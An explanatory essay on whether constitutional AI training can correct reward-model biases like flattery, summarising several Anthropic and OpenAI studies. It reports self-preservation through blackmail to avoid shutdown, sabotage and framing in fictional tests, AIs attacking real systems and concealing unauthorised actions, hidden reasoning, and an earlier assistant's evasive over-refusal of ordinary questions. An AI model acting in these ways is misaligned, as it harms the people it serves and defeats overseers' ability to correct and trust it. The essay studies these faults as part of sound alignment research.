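In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with an assistant trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, so it often complied with harmful requests. For example, when asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.

In the first stage, Bai and colleagues had this assistant correct its own answers. They instructed it to point out what was harmful in an answer, such as that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy, and then to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. They wrote 16 such pairs of instructions, called principles, and ran four revisions on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on the helpful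 assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

The second stage is RLHF with a language model instead of people judging harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the better one according to one of 16 further principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these roughly 183,000 AI labels and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against that reward model.

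Crowd-workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels for harm, at a given level of helpfulness. But the principles affect the assistant only through the training data. Once the reward model exists, a round of constitutional training works like any other round, and the reward model's biases still determine which habits become more common.

### Where an earlier bias can return

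Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model rather than the helpful assistant, which had already been tuned on human feedback, so a bias could not carry over through the assistant's weights. It can still carry over through the text. The helpful assistant wrote all the revised answers, as well as two answers to each of about 135,000 ordinary requests, and those answers went into the fine-tuning data without critique or revision. If the assistant tends to tell people who believe muscle turns into fat that they are basically right, the new model learns to do the same.

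The judge may also be biased. In the basic version it was a pretrained model, so it could bring in preferences from pretraining. In a second version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, and Bai and colleagues used the helpful assistant because it writes better reasoning. The labels meant to replace human judgments therefore came from a model that had learned to please human raters.

The reasoning judge's probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, which led to extreme behaviour in the trained policy. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted its labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60 to 40 label corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, however extreme the judge's original probability was. The restriction made training more stable, but it also limits how heavily the labels can penalise a bad answer on any one pair.

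Flattery would probably return most easily through the human comparisons. A question about muscle and fat is an ordinary request, so in the 2022 method it belongs with the prompts that people judged for helpfulness. If those people preferred agreement, the reward model would learn to score it higher. The AI labels all came from prompts meant to draw out harm, so they could reduce flattery on the muscle question only if the reward model generalised from those prompts to ordinary requests.

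They might not help even then. None of the 16 principles for revising answers mentions honesty or accuracy, though under two of them the assistant should address the user's harmful or problematic assumptions. Of the 16 principles for comparing answers, two mention honesty, while five tell the judge to prefer an answer that is polite, friendly, pleasant or cordial. This is a reasonable way to discourage abuse, which was the purpose, and Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles ad hoc for research. But a judge told to choose the friendlier answer might well choose the one that agrees with the user.

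The method also produced a habit rather close to flattery. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the assistant began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers to most hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues recognised this as overoptimisation and rewrote some principles to discourage overreacting and accusatory answers. This seemed to help, although they did not measure the improvement.

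Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the revised answers were generally less harmful. In one example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the third revision, the assistant explains that theft is illegal and suggests food banks. The fourth critique is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggests that a child asked it. The final answer leaves out the illegality.

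### A rater bias that the principles avoided

There is a good argument that constitutional training can undo such a bias. Raters' choices reflect whatever the raters like, including things they would not defend if asked, while a principle is a separate source of information. A developer who knows that raters enjoy flattery can write a rule against it, and a judge that follows the rule will produce labels that the raters would not have given. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, since a reward learned from different labels can reduce flattery instead of increasing it.

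Bai and colleagues report a case of this. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. After an objectionable question, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. When asked for the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond.

Bai and colleagues traced the RLHF assistant's evasiveness to a bias shared by the crowd-workers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The constitutional assistant was almost never evasive. When asked about careers for women, it named several fields and advised women to choose work they cared about.

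That result is encouraging, but the principles didn't have to undo a bias. The constitutional assistant had never learned to be evasive, because it started as a pretrained model and learned from text by an assistant that had never trained on the harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues replaced the biased labels before they could affect the new assistant, and did not try to remove evasiveness from one that had already learned it.

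Better instructions to human raters might also have corrected the bias. For the final comparisons between assistants, Bai and colleagues told crowd-workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, ratings of the older kind of assistant fell in the later stages of its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. So people could apply the written rule too. The correction seems to have depended on someone identifying the bias and writing down a rule against it.

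### How strong the correction must be

A principle can reduce a bias only if it addresses the trait the bias favours and the judge recognises that trait in an answer. The resulting penalty must also outweigh any remaining reward for the trait on the prompts where it appears. Drawing principles at random makes this harder, because a principle that addresses the trait is used only some of the time.

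Suppose the AI labels did cover the question about muscle, and that the judge chose the correcting reply 90% of the time under the two principles that mention honesty and chose each reply equally often under the other 14. The correcting reply then wins 55% of comparisons overall, so the new reward penalizes agreement by only 0.2 points. In the earlier example, two biased rounds had raised flattery from 20% to 64.9%. One round with this new reward, at β = 1, would lower it to about 60%, and it would take ten rounds to get back to 20%.

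The correction is easily lost. If the five principles about politeness and friendliness led the judge to choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time, agreement would win 51% of all comparisons, and training would slightly increase agreement. Without that effect, the correction could still be lost if the data included an equal number of human comparisons on the same prompts, with agreement winning 55% of them. The two sets of labels would cancel, and flattery would stay at 64.9%.

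A principle that named flattery and applied to every comparison would do much better. If the judge followed it 90% of the time, the penalty would be 2.2 points, and a single round would reduce flattery to 17%. But Bai and colleagues found the reward model more robust when they varied the principles than when they used one for every label. A developer might keep the variety but apply each principle against flattery often to prompts where users are wrong.

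None of this helps if the judge can't recognise the fault. Bai and colleagues tested language models on 438 pairs of answers with a known better choice. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned first, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human labels. Today's judges are far more capable than those models. But being able to identify the right answer isn't always enough. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested could often do so and still scored a wrong answer higher when a user suggested it.

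### Which principles do models follow?

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of a principle affects a model's choices. The study gave a small Llama model 185 principles, had it choose between two answers in each of 1,800 conversations, and compared its choices with people's. Principles that described what to look for, such as choosing the most reliable answer, matched human preferences better than principles that described what to avoid, such as choosing the least unreliable one.

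After fine-tuning, the pattern reversed, and the models did well on negatively worded principles but struggled with positively worded ones. If the same holds for flattery, a rule against praising weak work may be easier to teach than a rule in favour of candour. Kyrychenko and colleagues also cite work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made assistants fairly harmless, but that specific principles were better for steering finer details of behaviour. Flattery is probably one of those details.

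Choosing principles by how well they match human preferences risks copying the raters' bias into the constitution. One of the datasets Kyrychenko and colleagues used for this was the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, where Sharma and colleagues had found a preference for responses that agree with the user. A principle that always favoured correcting the user would disagree with some of those choices and score worse, so a developer who kept only the best-scoring principles might drop it.

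Kyrychenko and colleagues offer another method that avoids this problem because it needs no human preferences. It groups principles that lead to similar choices and keeps the most informative ones from each group. A model fine-tuned with 15 of the original 58 principles still performed well on safety tests and kept its ability in reasoning and mathematics. Those tests don't show whether removing the other 43 principles caused some narrower fault to return.

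### Teaching the reasons behind a principle

Newer forms of constitutional training also teach the model what its principles say and the reasons for them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this approach. It describes work at Anthropic to correct older Claude models that, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime.

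They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across those three tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
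| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also gave reasons for the behaviour had a much larger effect. To produce these, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training.

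Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, using about a 28th of the text, and it generalised better. In the advice examples, the user is tempted to break a rule and Claude only talks to them, whereas in the tests Claude itself faces the temptation and can act on it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, while training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on measures unlike the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

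The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether a biased model can correct itself. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, and it had the fault that the advice was meant to correct. In the final step, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. The examples barely worked without that step. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests, but training on its rewritten answers lowered the rate to about 1%. So a biased model can still be useful for judging or writing training data, at least when it can tell from the written principle what a good answer would look like.

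Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF to select examples of good behaviour in the dilemmas, but it did worse than a language model told what to look for. They think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in such situations. Anyone who used a biased reward model to choose corrective examples could have the same problem.

### Would it work on a reward model's bias?

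Kutasov and colleagues' results are less informative about biases that come from a reward model, because the researchers do not think a reward model caused the blackmail. They concluded that Anthropic's training was unlikely to have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, since misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning even in the ordinary training run. They mostly attribute the blackmail to a gap in the safety training, which was nearly all chat. In their view, when the model had tools and faced a dilemma, it fell back on expectations from pretraining, which included many stories about dangerous AIs. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety prompts made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tools went unused.

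Constitutional training can more easily teach behavior that earlier training left unspecified than counteract behavior that a reward encourages. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit its rewards in training environments that encourage this.

The odds rule leads to the same conclusion for flattery. Suppose constitutional training lowers the rate of flattery from 20% to 2%, and developers then go back to a reward model that gives flattery a 1-point bonus. At β = 1, with each round starting from the last policy, the rate would reach 13% after two rounds and 29% after three. Teaching the principles first delays the bias by a few rounds. To keep the rate low, the developers would also have to change the reward or repeat the constitutional training afterwards.

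Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of earlier training lasts through reinforcement learning. They trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, gave it ordinary fine-tuning, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The model kept its advantage over one that had not seen the documents, and both continued to improve. But the reward favoured the same behaviour as the documents, and a reward that favoured the opposite would be a much harder test.

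This study and those by Bai and colleagues and by Kyrychenko and colleagues mainly measured harmfulness, helpfulness, adherence to principles and misbehaviour in dilemmas. None of them applied constitutional training to a policy that a biased reward model had already made more flattering or long-winded. Their results make it plausible that constitutional training could reduce a learned bias, but don't show by how much.

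### Do the principles carry over to new situations?

Before ordinary fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on a large set of documents that resemble pretraining text. Some discuss Claude's constitution, and others are stories about AIs that behave well. This training cut the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many simply showed an AI handling a difficult conversation patiently, with narration that explained its thinking.

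But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a much less hopeful result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI behaves badly, and gave a third neither set. All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

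On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good behaviour and the copy trained on text about bad behaviour did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark, the copy trained on text about bad behaviour scored higher than the one trained on text about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. Perhaps any text about AI behaviour makes the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in it behaves.

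The content of the documents is a more likely reason for the disagreement than the amount of text, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Kutasov and colleagues saw a clear improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories. OpenAI's documents mostly described an AI choosing the right action in a particular kind of scenario, while Anthropic's described a whole character and its reasons. OpenAI also left out safety training, which might have built on what the documents taught. Neither study tested these explanations, and OpenAI's researchers say other kinds of document may work better.

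Anthropic's models also showed signs of incomplete learning. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave when the test gave the AI a different name. After training on the constitution, models still described their own beliefs differently from Claude's, as though some of what they had learned was about a character called Claude. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. For a bias like flattery, a developer would want to check that the correction holds when a customer gives the assistant another name and personality.

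Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a more sober assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which compared training methods and found that some carried over better than others, but it suggests that training that carries over well is not yet typical.

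Checking whether a bias remains is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a developer who reads a model's reasoning may miss one that training has only hidden. Lindsey's team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### What Anthropic expects of its constitution

Anthropic's current constitution is very different from the 32 short principles of 2022. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants Claude to have, and says that the document plays a crucial role in training. When Anthropic announced it, the company acknowledged that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will make Claude more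 likely to adopt good values. The experiments on blackmail support that expectation for one kind of fault.

A document that explains its reasons leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, which in training is often a model. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a critique from outside the company, points out that much of the text is deliberately hedged, so a lot depends on the training process. It asks Anthropic for an overview of that process and data on how the new constitution has changed Claude's behaviour. Both would help readers judge whether the training has undone a bias. Readers can tell from a constitution's text whether it instructs a model to correct a user who is wrong about muscle and fat, but not how much of the reward still comes from people who would rather hear that they are right.
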